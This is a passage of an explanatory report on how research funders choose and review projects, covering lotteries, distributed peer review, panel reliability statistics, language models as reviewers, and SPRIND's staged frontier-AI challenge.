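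An earlier round used the preferences of several funders, while another grant-maker, Lightspeed Grants, ran its own process at the same time. This arrangement could suit a coalition like the one behind the Alignment Project, whose members don't have to agree on which research to fund. The estimates are also useful after the money has run out. In *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025), the fund published recommendations beyond Tallinn's budget for other donors to consider.

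### Partial lotteries

Reviewers often reach a point where they cannot tell which of the remaining proposals are better. In a partial lottery, reviewers first decide which proposals are good enough to fund, and the funder then draws lots among some or all of those. Some funders draw lots only to break ties, as the Swiss National Science Foundation does according to SmartyGrants' *Grants go random to beat bias*, which also lists lotteries in New Zealand, Germany and Austria.

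The British Academy, which supports the humanities and social sciences, has used a much broader lottery for its small research grants since 2022. Its fellows check each application against a quality threshold, and all those that pass, about 60%, enter the lottery. The British Academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025) reports that the number of applicants rose by about 70%. Researchers of Asian or Asian British heritage made up 13% of applicants before the change and 19% after it, and their share of awards rose from 11% to 17%.

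Both shares rose by six percentage points, so most of the change in who won seems to come from who applied. Some people may have applied because they thought a lottery gave them a better chance than a conventional panel. The Academy compared the years before and after the change but had no group of similar applicants still under the old system, so other causes are possible. It said three years was too short to judge the research itself, and extended the trial to 2028.

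The UK Metascience Unit, a government team that tests ways of funding research, was less enthusiastic after running its own trials and simulations, and in *A year in metascience (2025)* it judged the evidence too weak to call partial randomisation a highly effective tool. The Unit's version applies only to fundable proposals close to the point where the budget runs out, so it changes fewer decisions than the Academy's.

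A lottery helps an unusual idea only if reviewers score it high enough to enter the draw. If they admit every proposal with a mean score of at least 6, A and B have the same chance, but with a threshold of 7, B never enters. In a small programme, the draw might also pick three teams with nearly the same approach. The funder could avoid this by drawing again whenever a winner duplicates a team already in the programme.

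### Asking applicants to judge one another

A lottery still requires someone to read every application. In distributed peer review, the applicants do this themselves, each scoring a handful of rival proposals. The Volkswagen Foundation, a private German research funder, tested the method alongside its usual expert panel. In *Distributed Peer Review*, Tom Stafford, who worked on the evaluation, called the trial the first formal side-by-side comparison that he and his colleagues knew of. The Research on Research Institute, which evaluated the trial, reported in its summary, *Democratising funding evaluation can slash the time it takes*, that the method cut the time to a decision by more than half. Social Science Space reported that applicants were on average as confident in their expertise as the panel's reviewers, though confidence is weak evidence of good judgement.

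UK Research and Innovation (UKRI) used distributed peer review in 2025 to choose fellows who would study how AI is changing science. The UK funded 18 of the 29 fellows, and American and Canadian funders paid for the rest. Each applicant reviewed eight to ten proposals, according to UKRI's *International fellowships to explore AI's impact on science*. Applicants had four weeks to finish their reviews, and UKRI warned that it would reject the applications of those who did not (UKRI, 2025).

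The UK Metascience Unit found that distributed review took 53–65% less time than typical UKRI calls, saving about three months. It also used the unusually large number of reviews to measure how consistent the scores were. On a scale where 1 means complete agreement, consistency was 0.4 with three reviewers per proposal and 0.7 with nine. Many applicants are wary before such a trial, however. Wonkhe's *Metascience comes of age* reports that 66.2% of those surveyed strongly or very strongly disagreed that the process would find appropriate reviewers for their application.

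Part of the saving comes from moving work to the applicants. If each proposal gets eight reviews, a call with 100 applications needs 800 reviews, whereas a conventional panel with three reviewers per proposal needs 300. Applicants may benefit from doing the reviews. In the Metascience Unit's survey, 84% said that reviewing had expanded their knowledge of the field, and 88% said it had improved their grant writing.

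The obvious danger is that applicants will mark down their rivals. In the German trial, the foundation excluded outlying scores, which protects A from a hostile reviewer but also removes one of B's two 10s. UKRI's *Next-generation AI* (2026), a set of rules for a call on making AI systems easier to explain, takes a different approach:

1. UKRI divides the applications into two pools, and applicants in one pool review only proposals from the other.
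2. No two applicants review each other, and nobody reviews a proposal from their own institution.
3. Reviewers score each proposal from 1 to 6, and UKRI ranks the proposals within each pool by their average score.
4. Independent moderators look at widely divergent scores and advise on which reviews to exclude. An applicant who repeatedly gives low scores without good reason may lose their own chance of a grant.
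5. UKRI sorts the proposals into three tiers by rank. It may then adjust the selection to avoid duplicating its other major investments and to cover a range of research areas.

Because of the two pools, applicants cannot improve their rank by giving a rival a low score. This works only if the funder compares ranks, not raw scores, across the pools. Otherwise, low scores for one pool would help everyone in the other. Social Science Space adds that pools seem to work best when the proposals are similar, but a programme that backs very different approaches has dissimilar proposals.

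Distributed review, in which applicants score each other's proposals, is harder to use for teams that hope to start companies. A chip designer would be reluctant to send an unfinished design to eight competitors, even if they had promised to keep it confidential. Applicants might also share mistaken assumptions about what will work, in which case adding more reviewers would make the scores more consistent but not more accurate. The method is better suited to large calls for small academic grants, and UKRI plans to use it for more of its high-volume calls from October 2026.

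UKRI is also testing faster ways to make the first cut, including rejection by its own staff. Some organisations have already gone further. Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026) reports that AI rejected half of the applications to a UKRI-funded cybersecurity call before anyone had read them. For its own assessments, UKRI will start more cautiously by running AI on past applications and comparing its conclusions with the decisions people made. Agreement would show that AI can imitate UKRI's panels, but not how good the panels' decisions were.

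## How reliable expert panels are

If a second panel of equally good experts judged the same proposals, it would choose some different winners. The number of different winners depends on inter-rater reliability, the extent to which reviewers agree when they score the same proposals. The usual measure runs from 0 to 1 and gives the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the proposals. At 0.2, one-fifth of the variation comes from those differences and the rest comes from the reviewers and from chance. Researchers commonly consider 0.75 or more good.

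### Two committees judging the same papers

NeurIPS, one of the main AI research conferences, ran an unusually direct test of panel reliability in 2014. The conference accepts about a quarter of the papers it receives, and that year its chairs sent roughly a tenth of submissions to two separate committees. Cortes and Lawrence (2021) report in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* that the committees disagreed on 43 of 166 papers. One accepted 43 papers and the other 44, with only 22 in common. A different committee would therefore have replaced about half of the accepted papers.

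The conference repeated the experiment in 2021, when it had more than five times as many submissions. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports little change. The two committees disagreed on 23% of 882 papers, compared with 35% if they had accepted papers at random. Each rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. Many of the disagreements were over borderline papers, and the rate falls to 16% if near misses count as agreement. But on 24 papers, one committee voted unanimously to accept and the other unanimously to reject.

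Beygelzimer and colleagues also worked out what would have happened if the conference had been more or less selective.

| Papers accepted | Acceptance rate | Share the other committee would reject | Improvement on random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only those chosen for special presentation | 3.1% | 88.8% | 8% |
| All except borderline acceptances | 16.0% | 63.2% | 25% |
| Actual decisions | 22.7% | 50.6% | 35% |
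| Actual decisions plus borderline rejections | 34.4% | 42.7% | 35% |

The committees agreed on the top papers little more than chance would predict. One chose 29 papers for special presentation and the other chose 25, with three in common. This may be partly because they also considered how many people a paper would interest, which is a matter of taste. Still, a funder that asks its panel to pick a few winners from a large field is setting the task these committees did worst.

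Discussion barely changed how far the two committees agreed. The correlation between their average scores was 0.575 when authors first saw the reviews and 0.586 after authors had replied and reviewers had talked. If discussion had brought reviewers closer to the right answer, the two committees should also have moved closer to each other. Members of one committee can come to agree among themselves without moving closer to the other committee, so a unanimous decision by one is weak evidence that another would decide the same way.

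### Agreement on grant proposals

The most discouraging result comes from medicine, where Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) recreated the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) review process with 43 reviewers and 25 applications. Their paper, *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, found no agreement among reviewers about an application's quality, in either the scores or the written comments. According to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great*, each reviewer consistently gave worse scores to applications in which she found more weaknesses, but reviewers differed in how harshly they scored a given number of weaknesses.

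All 25 applications were good enough to win funding eventually, which matters because reliability depends on how much the proposals differ in quality. Suppose differences in quality add 0.4 to the variance of the scores and reviewers' errors add 0.6, so that reliability is 0.4. If the funder keeps only the best applications, differences in quality might add just 0.1. Reliability then falls to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.6) = 0.14 even though the reviewers are as accurate as before, an effect statisticians call restricted range.

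In *Local versus global inter-rater reliability for evaluating the internal validity*, Erosheva, Martinková and Lee analysed real scores from 72 applications to a biomedical programme, each assessed by three reviewers. The reliability of a single reviewer was about 0.4 across all 72 applications, but low and sometimes zero within small groups of the best ones. The researchers concluded that Pier's result does not show that reviewers fail to agree across the full range of applications.

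Restricted range is probably not the whole explanation. In another experiment, 412 scientists reviewed 48 NIH applications, half of which had not won funding, and the average of three reviewers still had a reliability of only 0.2. A board choosing between finalists also faces a restricted range, so the low figure may be the relevant one for it. Erosheva and colleagues suggested making it a separate task to tell the best applications apart, since reviewers who score every application on one scale have not been asked to do this.

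Most studies of ordinary grant schemes fall between these results. *Heterogeneity of Inter-Rater Reliabilities of Grant Peer Reviews and Its Determinants* (Mutz, Bornmann and Daniel, 2012) analysed 23,414 ratings by the Austrian Science Fund's reviewers and found a reliability of 0.26. Reviewers of journal articles are slightly more reliable. *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews* (Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel, 2010) found an average of 0.34 across the studies it combined.

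The largest recent study, *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026), started from 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders and found single-reviewer reliabilities between 0.18 and 0.29. Most of the disagreement was specific to the combination of reviewer and application. Removing every reviewer's general tendency to be strict or lenient would have reduced disagreement by only about 1.5%, so a funder would gain little by replacing harsh reviewers or correcting their scores.

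Expertise did not make reviewers agree more. Specialists disagreed about 15% more than general panel members, perhaps because they noticed problems on which informed people differ, or because they received the hardest applications. Reviewers who had to study an application in depth disagreed about 6% less. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise* also found that more expert pairs of reviewers agreed no more often than less expert pairs. Pairs agreed on whether to fund 81–82% of the weaker applications but only 33–35% of the top-scoring ones.

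*Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* found much better agreement among reviewers for a large European fellowship programme, who gave very similar scores both before and after their meetings. But similar scores do not necessarily mean high reliability. Of the four Norwegian funders, the Dam Foundation had the smallest disagreements and also the lowest reliability, because its reviewers gave nearly every application a similar score. Such scores are little help in choosing between applications.

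### What more reviewers can fix

Averaging several reviews reduces the effect of individual errors while leaving the differences between proposals unchanged. If one reviewer has reliability r, the average of k reviewers has reliability

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

This is the Spearman–Brown formula. If a single reviewer has a reliability of 0.2, a panel of three has a reliability of 0.6 / 1.4 = 0.43, and a panel of ten has 2 / 2.8 = 0.71. The last column below applies this to a funder that keeps the better half of a large field, assuming that quality and errors both follow a bell curve.

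| Reviewers | Reliability if r = 0.2 | Reliability if r = 0.3 | Share of those kept that belong in the worse half (r = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 35% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.56 | 27% |
| 5 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 23% |
| 10 | 0.71 | 0.81 | 18% |
| 20 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 13% |

The first few extra reviewers help most. Going from one to three cuts the error rate by eight percentage points, while going from ten to twenty cuts it by only five. Hesselberg and colleagues calculated that the Norwegian funders would need between 8 and 14 reviewers per application to reach a reliability of 0.75, which few grant schemes could manage.

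The formula fits some of the evidence well. The UK Metascience Unit measured a consistency of 0.4 with three reviewers. The formula then predicts 0.67 with nine, and the unit measured 0.7. If each NeurIPS committee in 2021 had three reviewers, the correlation between the committees implies a single-reviewer reliability of about 0.32, close to the average for journals.

For the 2014 NeurIPS conference, Cortes and Lawrence estimated that about half of the variation in a reviewer's scores reflected views that other reviewers shared, after correcting for strict and lenient reviewers. With three such reviewers per committee, the correlation between the two committees' scores should have been 0.75, but it was 0.55. This may be because reviewers on the same committee influenced one another and so appeared more reliable than they were.

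The number of mistakes also depends on how selective the funder is. *Assessing quality of selection procedures* (2022) estimated what share of the winners in several grant schemes did not belong among the best applicants. The share was 75% for a scheme that funded 5% of applications, with two reviewers each and a reliability of 0.14. It was 18% for a scheme that funded 51%, with more than four reviewers each and a reliability of 0.37. The study offered these figures as illustrations of its method, and it took the average opinion of a very large number of reviewers as the correct answer.

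That average could be wrong. Suppose 10% of the variation in scores reflects quality, 10% reflects a preference that all reviewers share, such as a liking for methods they were trained in, and 80% is individual error. Reliability is still 0.2, because agreement on a prejudice looks the same in the data as agreement on quality. The average score of ten reviewers then has a correlation of 0.60 with quality, compared with 0.85 if all their agreement reflected quality. Even with an unlimited number of reviewers, the correlation could not exceed 0.71.

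Shared bias is especially harmful to a parallel programme because it can exclude a whole approach, and adding members with the same training makes the exclusion more certain. Cortes and Lawrence argued that when reviewers are bound to make mistakes, inconsistent mistakes may be preferable, because reviewers then don't reject the same kind of work every time. To reduce a shared bias, a funder has to find reviewers who don't share it, even though they will probably lower the panel's measured reliability.

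### Whether scores predict results

Although reviewers may disagree with one another, an analysis of 137,215 grants that NIH awarded between 1980 and 2008 suggests that, on average, they identify the better research. NIH gives each application a percentile score, where 0 is the best. Among applicants with similar records in the same field and year, a score about ten points worse was associated with 15% fewer citations, 7% fewer publications, 14% fewer patents and 19% fewer papers in the most-cited 1%. The reviewers had apparently learned something from the proposals that they could not have learned from the applicants' CVs.

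In *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016) analysed the same data and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They kept only the 102,740 grants with scores of 20 or better, because NIH now rarely funds anything worse. Within this group, scores explained about 1% of the variation in results. In random pairs of one grant with above-average citations and one with below-average citations, the more cited grant had the better score only 54% of the time. Of the grants with a perfect score of zero, 17% produced no citations.

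Restricted range explains some of the difference. The first analysis included grants that scored worse than 40, which reviewers could more easily tell apart from the best. Scores can separate strong applications from mediocre ones and still be of little use for ranking the strong ones.

The two analyses also measured different things. The first compared average results, and the second tested how well a score predicts the result of a single grant. Both can be right because citations vary so much. The average grant in the full dataset received 291 citations, with a standard deviation of 574. In Fang and colleagues' figures, a score ten points better was still associated with about 96 more citations. A funder with thousands of grants would gain a lot from that difference, but luck and other causes could easily outweigh it when a jury is choosing between two teams.

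Fang and colleagues also suspected that part of the link between scores and citations came from two unrelated trends. Citations per paper roughly doubled between 1980 and 2004, and NIH funded fewer applications with poor scores over the years, so recent grants had both better scores and more citations. This cannot explain the whole link, because the link remained when the first analysis compared only grants from the same year.

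For a funder that needs one outstanding success, average citations may be the wrong measure. Both analyses found that the very best scores stood out. In the first, grants scoring near zero each produced about 0.05 more papers in the most-cited 0.1% than grants scoring 10, a difference roughly equal to the average grant's total. Grants scoring 20 produced almost no more of these papers than grants scoring 30. A board could reasonably take reviewers' exceptional enthusiasm seriously and ignore small differences among lower-ranked proposals.

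Neither analysis included applications that NIH rejected, so neither can show how many good projects NIH missed. About 1% of the funded grants had scores worse than 50. NIH staff had funded these out of score order, and they received more citations than expected from their scores. The staff may have seen merit that the reviewers missed, but they chose very few applications, so the result does not show that they would do better than the reviewers if they chose all of them.

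For the 2014 NeurIPS experiment, Cortes and Lawrence found about half of the rejected papers elsewhere and counted their citations seven years after the conference. The correlation between scores and citations was 0.22 among rejected papers and 0.05 among accepted ones, the latter statistically indistinguishable from zero. The most-cited rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted papers. The committees were therefore better at recognising weak papers than outstanding ones, whereas NIH scores were most informative at the top.

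Reviewers' confidence predicted the citations of accepted papers better than their overall scores did, with a correlation of 0.25. Cortes and Lawrence suspected that clearly explained papers both made reviewers more confident and attracted more citations. Reviewers' answers to a separate question about whether a paper might have a major impact also predicted citations better than the overall scores, with a correlation of 0.16. This is a reason for a board to ask about potential impact separately, rather than combine impact, rigour and clarity in one score.

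### Risk and novelty

Critics often claim that panels reject unusual ideas. In *An experimental study of simulated grant peer review*, 605 participants scored short summaries of proposals on the NIH scale, where 1 is best. A strong proposal averaged 1.95. Versions of it averaged 2.78 with a riskier investigator, 3.49 with a riskier approach, and 4.03 with both. *Peer review*, which also reports experiments with such summaries, found that most reviewers marked down every type of risk but disagreed about how much.

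These experiments show a penalty for risk, which is different from a bias against novelty. Participants gave the riskier approach an innovation score of 2.33, slightly worse than the original's 2.08 (lower is better). Reviewers are right to mark down a proposal that has become riskier without becoming more promising. But the penalty is a mistake when the funder will use only the best result and the riskier proposal has a better chance of producing an outstanding one. Reviewers who worked from summaries also could not ask whether the team had a plan for dealing with the risk.

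In experiments with university researchers, evaluators gave lower scores to highly novel proposals and to proposals close to their own field. In later experiments, evaluators who saw other people's scores lowered their own after seeing a lower score by more than they raised them after seeing a higher one. A novel proposal could therefore lose points twice on such a panel, first when members read it and again when they compare scores. A board can avoid some of the second effect by collecting written scores before anyone speaks.

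The analysis of NIH grants gives some evidence that reviewers do not avoid the boldest work, because good scores predicted the most-cited papers even better than they predicted citations in general. But highly cited papers are not always novel, and researchers with unusual ideas may have been rejected or may never have applied.

### Language models as reviewers

Language models could supply extra reviews at little cost. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts that ten reviews will be much more reliable than three, but only if reviewers make independent errors. Ten runs of the same model share that model's mistaken assumptions, so averaging them removes only the differences between runs. Using models from different developers would help if their errors differ, which a funder would have to check.

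Researchers often test such a model by comparing its scores with those of human reviewers. *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (2026) points out that low agreement among people limits how well any model can do on this test. If one reviewer has a reliability of 0.2, even a model that perfectly predicted the average opinion of all possible reviewers would correlate with that reviewer's scores at only √0.2 ≈ 0.45. Its correlation with the average of three such reviewers, which has a reliability of 0.43, could reach √0.43 ≈ 0.65.

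Two reviewers with a reliability of 0.2 give scores that correlate at only 0.2, so a model whose scores correlate at 0.3 with a reviewer's would agree with that reviewer more closely than a second reviewer does. The model might still be a poor judge of research. *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* uses data from a 1997 study by Wennerås and Wold, who found that Swedish reviewers had favoured men. A model that reproduced those scores would also reproduce the bias. A better test would compare the model's scores with what the projects went on to achieve, though this takes years, and the model must not have learned the results in training.

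Applicants can use language models too. If many of them do, their proposals may become more alike in clarity and polish, and reviewers would lose a signal that seems to have been useful at NeurIPS. Measured reliability could fall for the same reason as in Pier's study, because the written proposals would differ less. Losing the signal would be a problem if clear writing had shown that a team understood its own plan, but not if polish had been hiding weak ideas. In the first case, a board might learn more from an interview than from a better-written document.

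### What applies to a small jury

If each of the ten members of SPRIND's jury had a reliability of 0.2 and judged every team independently, their average score would have a reliability of 0.71. If eight of them deferred to the two who knew the subject, the reliability would fall to about 0.33, the same as for two reviewers. This is a real risk when the teams work on subjects as different as robotics and the internal weights of neural networks, because few people can judge both. The Norwegian evidence also suggests that the two specialists might well disagree.

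The NeurIPS experiments are probably the closest evidence on how reliable such a jury would be, because they concern AI research and test the decisions of whole committees. But a conference committee judges a finished paper, while a jury backing a research direction has to make a forecast. The jury can also question the team and ask for a demonstration, which conference reviewers cannot do. None of these experiments had two juries choose between the same research programmes, so we don't know whether these differences make a jury more or less reliable than a conference committee.

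Panels can reject weak work more reliably than they can rank strong work, and this is the finding most likely to carry over to AI research programmes. An analysis of 2,705 Australian medical proposals found that, after allowing for chance differences between panel members, 9% would always have won funding, 61% would never have won it and 29% would have won it sometimes. A jury could look for the same three groups, accept the clear winners, reject the clear failures, and choose from the middle group by lot or by what each team would add to the programme.

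It is less clear whether the findings on predicting results apply to SPRIND. A medical grant can succeed by producing several well-cited papers, while SPRIND's teams are meant to become leading AI companies. There have been too few such companies to test whether experts can pick them in advance. Scores that predict citations might not predict this kind of success at all, particularly if it depends more on hiring and raising money than on the original idea.

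A jury can at least measure its own consistency. Each member would score every team in writing before the first meeting, and the funder would then divide the ten members at random into two groups of five and compare their average scores. If single-reviewer reliability is 0.2, the two sets of averages should correlate at about 0.56. With only ten teams, the standard error would be about 0.29, which is too large for a precise answer. With 100 applicants it would fall to about 0.08, so the best time to run the test is during the first selection, before the jury has rejected most of the field.

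## Stage reviews that continue, redirect or stop a team

SPRIND's jury will review its ten AI teams in February 2027 and can let at most six continue, so it must stop at least four even if all ten have done well. The jury chose the ten from a shortlist of proposals at pitch days on 24 and 25 June 2026.

### SPRIND's criteria, stages and milestones

Besides setting its tenfold entry threshold, SPRIND ruled out several kinds of proposal in advance, including copies of established models, conventional AI agents and plans whose main idea was to use more computing power. The jury judges what remains on four criteria:

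- Approach: the idea could start a new generation of AI, instead of improving the current one.
- Implementation: the plan of work is realistic, with concrete and measurable milestones.
- Team: its members combine technical expertise with the ability to run a company, and can point to systems they have already released.
- Economic viability: the budget is good value, and the idea could make money and attract more funding.

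Only the first criterion is mainly about the idea. A researcher with a new theory but no experience of running anything would do badly on the other three. The winners include companies that grew out of universities such as Oxford and ETH Zurich, according to SPRIND's *Ten Teams Selected for Next Frontier AI* (2026), but several of their founders had built AI at companies such as Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

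The challenge has three stages, and the amounts below are maximums before value-added tax.

| Stage | Teams | Length | Money per team | Total | Share of all the money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 7 months | €3 million | €30 million | 24% |
| 2 | 6 | 8 months | €8 million | €48 million | 39% |
| 3 | 3 | 9 months | €15.5 million | €46.5 million | 37% |

The total is 30 + 48 + 46.5 = €124.5 million. The first cut comes after about a quarter of the money has been spent, and the second, due in October 2027, after 63%. Successive halving would spend a third before the first cut. A team that lasts all 24 months receives €26.5 million, and the three finalists together receive 64% of the total. SPRIND hopes each finalist will then raise up to €1 billion, which would have to come from outside investors, according to The Next Web's *SPRIND opens applications for €125M competition to build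 Europe’s first frontier AI* (2026).

Nelson's argument for parallel work depends on the first stage being both cheap and informative. SPRIND's first stage is cheap, but how informative it is depends on what the teams can show after seven months. The milestones become more demanding at each stage.

| Stage | Research | Engineering and products | Business |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First evidence for the central idea, such as a technical report; models or code that suggest a new way to improve AI by scaling it up | Research processes that can grow with the company | Updated plan for stage 2; spending controls; new academic and business contacts |
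| 2 | Claims about scaling confirmed or refuted; first "technical secrets", giving a 5–10-fold gain on relevant measures | Production-ready engineering; a growing collection of the team's own data | Talks begun on long-term computing power and with corporate research departments |
| 3 | Clear scaling laws, which relate a system's performance to the resources used to build it | Working prototype; applications in testing | First long-term industry partners; computing power secured; records ready for large investors |

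Most competent teams could probably meet the first-stage milestones. If nine teams pass, the jury can't use the milestones to choose which six to keep. The second-stage target is also lower than it looks, since a team that promised a tenfold improvement to enter the challenge could meet the target with a fivefold one, possibly on a different measure.

At each review, the jury reads the milestone evidence, technical reports and updated plans, hears the teams pitch, and decides whether each should "go", "pivot" or "stop". A pivot lets a team keep its funding while it changes direction. The team would enter the second stage with €8 million and no first-stage evidence for its new idea, so the jury would be relying mostly on its opinion of the team's members. If a pivoting team takes one of the six places, it may displace a team whose original idea was working.

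SPRIND has announced no departures or changes of direction among the ten teams so far. It has also started challenges in robotics and medicine, and the robotics teams will have 36 months and four stages, according to SPRIND's *Introducing the Next Frontier Robotics Challenge*.

### Comparing approaches that have no test in common

According to SPRIND's *Meet the jury*, the jury asks whether each team could build a lab that shifts the global frontier if it "executes well and then receives serious scale-up capital". A team that would build something useful but regional or derivative does not advance. This lets the jury compare a robotics company with a language-model company by the same standard. But the question assumes good execution, which the third criterion asks the jury to judge. The answer is also a forecast that nobody can check by the next review, and every kind of evidence available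 for it can mislead.

A shared benchmark, a fixed set of tasks that every team attempts, shows whose system performs best on them today. That favours mature technology, and a system that controls robots can't take a programming test at all. A benchmark can also become too easy. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures the length of task at which a model fails half the time, based on how long a skilled person would need. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR warned that its current tasks cannot reliably measure anything above 16 hours, a level that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had already reached. The tasks could not distinguish a system that can manage 20 hours from one that can manage 60. METR also corrected its method in March 2026, which lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. A jury that had chosen between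 two teams on a smaller margin might have picked the wrong one.

Milestones written for each team avoid the need for a common test, but they measure progress against a plan, so the result depends on how ambitious the plan was. If one team promises to halve its energy use and does so, while another promises a 20-fold reduction and achieves an eightfold one, the second team has missed its milestone despite producing a much better result. Teams that expect the jury to count missed milestones will promise less. To counter this, outside experts can estimate the chance of meeting each milestone when the team sets it, so that the jury can give more credit for the difficult ones.

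The jury can also extrapolate from small experiments. This measures how quickly an approach improves as it gets more computing power, which matters more for a new approach than how good it is now. Suppose each tenfold increase in computing power multiplies a system's error rate by a constant r. After k such increases, the error rate is

e × r^k

where e is the error rate in the smallest experiment. In the example below, an established method has e = 20% and r = 0.8, while a new one has e = 30% and r = 0.7.

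| Computing power | Established method | New method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 30% |
| 10 | 16% | 21% |
| 100 | 12.8% | 14.7% |
| 1,000 | 10.2% | 10.3% |
| 10,000 | 8.2% | 7.2% |

A team with only enough computing power for the first three rows will lose every direct comparison, even though its method is better at a large scale. However, the forecast is sensitive to small errors. Suppose the team has run only the first two experiments and got a lucky result in the second, where the new method's true error rate is 22.5% instead of 21%. Then r is 0.75, and the new method overtakes the old one at about two million times the starting computing power instead of about 1,000 times. A third experiment at 100 times the starting computing power would help, because the two values of r predict different error rates there, 14.7% and 16.9%. Even then, either trend could level off later. SPRIND's timetable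 allows for some of this uncertainty, since teams need only suggest a scaling effect in the first stage and have until the second to confirm or refute it.

A funder can also pay an independent team to test what the competing teams have built. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, does this in its programmes. The testers can use data the competing teams have never seen to check whether a result holds outside the laboratory that produced it. But the testers need something that works well enough to test, which some teams won't have after seven months. An unsuitable test also distorts every team's result in the same way, and after several rounds the teams may learn to build for the testers' preferences. ARIA, the UK research agency, included a version of this in a 2026 funding call. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* describes two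 tracks, one for teams that build and verify security-critical software or hardware components and one for adversarial evaluation, in which testers try to make a system fail.

Because SPRIND's teams are so different, comparing each one with the best existing technology in its own field may be more useful than comparing it with the other nine. The jury would have to update that comparison at every review. If established methods became three times as efficient each year, a team that had a tenfold advantage in July 2026 and kept producing the same results would have a fivefold advantage in February 2027 and almost none by July 2028.

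### How often early cuts lose the best team

Suppose one of the ten teams would turn out best if SPRIND funded them all to the end. If the first review keeps that team with probability 0.9, and the second keeps it with probability 0.8, its chance of reaching the final stage is

0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72

Choosing at random would give the best team a 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 chance of passing both reviews. The jury in this example does much better than that, but it still eliminates the best team 28% of the time. Most of the loss happens at the second review. Raising the team's chance of passing that review from 0.8 to 0.9 would lift its overall chance to 81%, while raising its chance at the first review from 0.9 to 0.95 would lift it only to 76%.

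The calculation leaves out any better team that the jury rejected in June 2026. If the best applicant had a 60% chance of being among the ten, its overall chance of reaching the final stage is 43%.

An average of 0.9 can also hide a serious weakness. The first review might keep the best team 98% of the time when that team's approach gives quick results, but 82% of the time when it starts slowly. If both cases are equally likely, the average is 0.9, but nine in ten mistakes affect slow starters. A public funder may most need to protect these teams, since private investors are also likely to prefer quick results.

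Stopping a team by mistake matters most when that team is far ahead of the rest, because its loss could remove most of the programme's value. If several teams are almost equally good, losing one of them matters little, particularly to a funder that wants three winners.

The simplest remedy is to cut fewer teams. Keeping eight teams in the second stage would cost SPRIND €16 million more or reduce each team's share from €8 million to €6 million.

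Another is re-entry, which lets a team that lost its funding compete again. Suppose the best team, if dropped at the first review, survives on private money half the time and can then rejoin at the second review with the same 80% chance. This adds 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 4 percentage points, raising its chance from 72% to 76%. Re-entry helps only teams that stay together, and investors may treat the jury's decision as a reason not to fund them. SPRIND makes survival a little easier by taking no shares in the companies, letting them keep the rights to their results, and encouraging them to raise private money before, during and after the challenge.

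Others may also continue an idea after its team stops. If a team does not use its results commercially, SPRIND can require the team to license them to others on fair terms. SPRIND keeps this right until three years after the team's agreement ends. A licence would help if others can learn the idea from code and reports, but much less if the idea depends on what the researchers know.

A funder can also keep a reserve for teams near the cutoff. A reserve of €12 million would support all four teams dropped in the first review for another seven months at the first-stage rate. SPRIND's maximum awards total almost all of its €125 million budget, so it would have to fund the reserve by advancing fewer teams or paying them less. Supporting only the seventh-ranked team for three more months would cost about €1.3 million.

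An extension is worth paying for if it could change the decision, for instance because a training run is nearly finished or the processors arrived late. Many teams will say they are three months from a breakthrough, so the jury should agree in advance on the result it expects to see. SPRIND has not announced arrangements for re-entry or for reserve funds.

### How ARPA-E changed and ended projects

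The US Department of Energy's Advanced Research Projects Agency–Energy (ARPA-E) gives its programme directors much more freedom than SPRIND's timetable gives its jury. They review each project every three months and can lengthen, shorten, enlarge, reduce or end it. Goldstein and Kearney (2020) used the agency's internal data to study these decisions in *Know when to fold 'em*. The two had earlier analysed such data for *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017) by the National Academies, the main scientific advisers to the US government.

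The law requires programme directors to recommend ending projects that fall short, but they rarely did. Of 440 completed projects, 25 (about 6%) ended early. Directors rated projects green if they were on track, yellow if they had missed milestones but could recover, and red if they had missed important milestones and might not recover. The table shows how ratings changed from one quarter to the next.

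| Rating this quarter | Red next quarter | Yellow next quarter | Green next quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 66% | 29% | 5% |
| Yellow | 8% | 71% | 21% |
| Green | 1% | 21% | 78% |

About a third of red ratings improved within three months. A rule that ended any project after two red quarters in a row would therefore have stopped roughly two-thirds of the projects that turned red, including some that later improved and ran to full term. The National Academies defended the directors' discretion, arguing that a project can fall behind for reasons unrelated to the research, such as a lead scientist's illness.

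These recoveries may be overstated. When a team missed a milestone, the director might lower the target, postpone the date or remove the milestone. At least 45% of projects had a milestone added or removed, and this count leaves out many changes to targets and dates. A rating could therefore improve because the team had solved its problem or because the director had relaxed or removed the milestone, and the data don't show which. Directors also made some milestones harder when teams met them too easily, which is a sensible correction when teams promise less than they can deliver.

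On average, projects gained half a year and $0.2 million, compared with an average award of $2.3 million. Goldstein and Kearney found that staff adjusted timelines especially often and responded more to poor performance than to strong. SPRIND rewards strong performers more, since a team that passes the first review receives a much larger sum.

Goldstein and Kearney also found that projects whose budget or timeline ARPA-E had cut were less likely to produce early results, such as publications, than projects that ended up a similar size. This suggests that directors were cutting weak projects. The cuts themselves may instead have reduced early results, for example by forcing a team to lay off staff mid-experiment. Nobody knows what the 25 projects that ended early would have achieved with the rest of their money.

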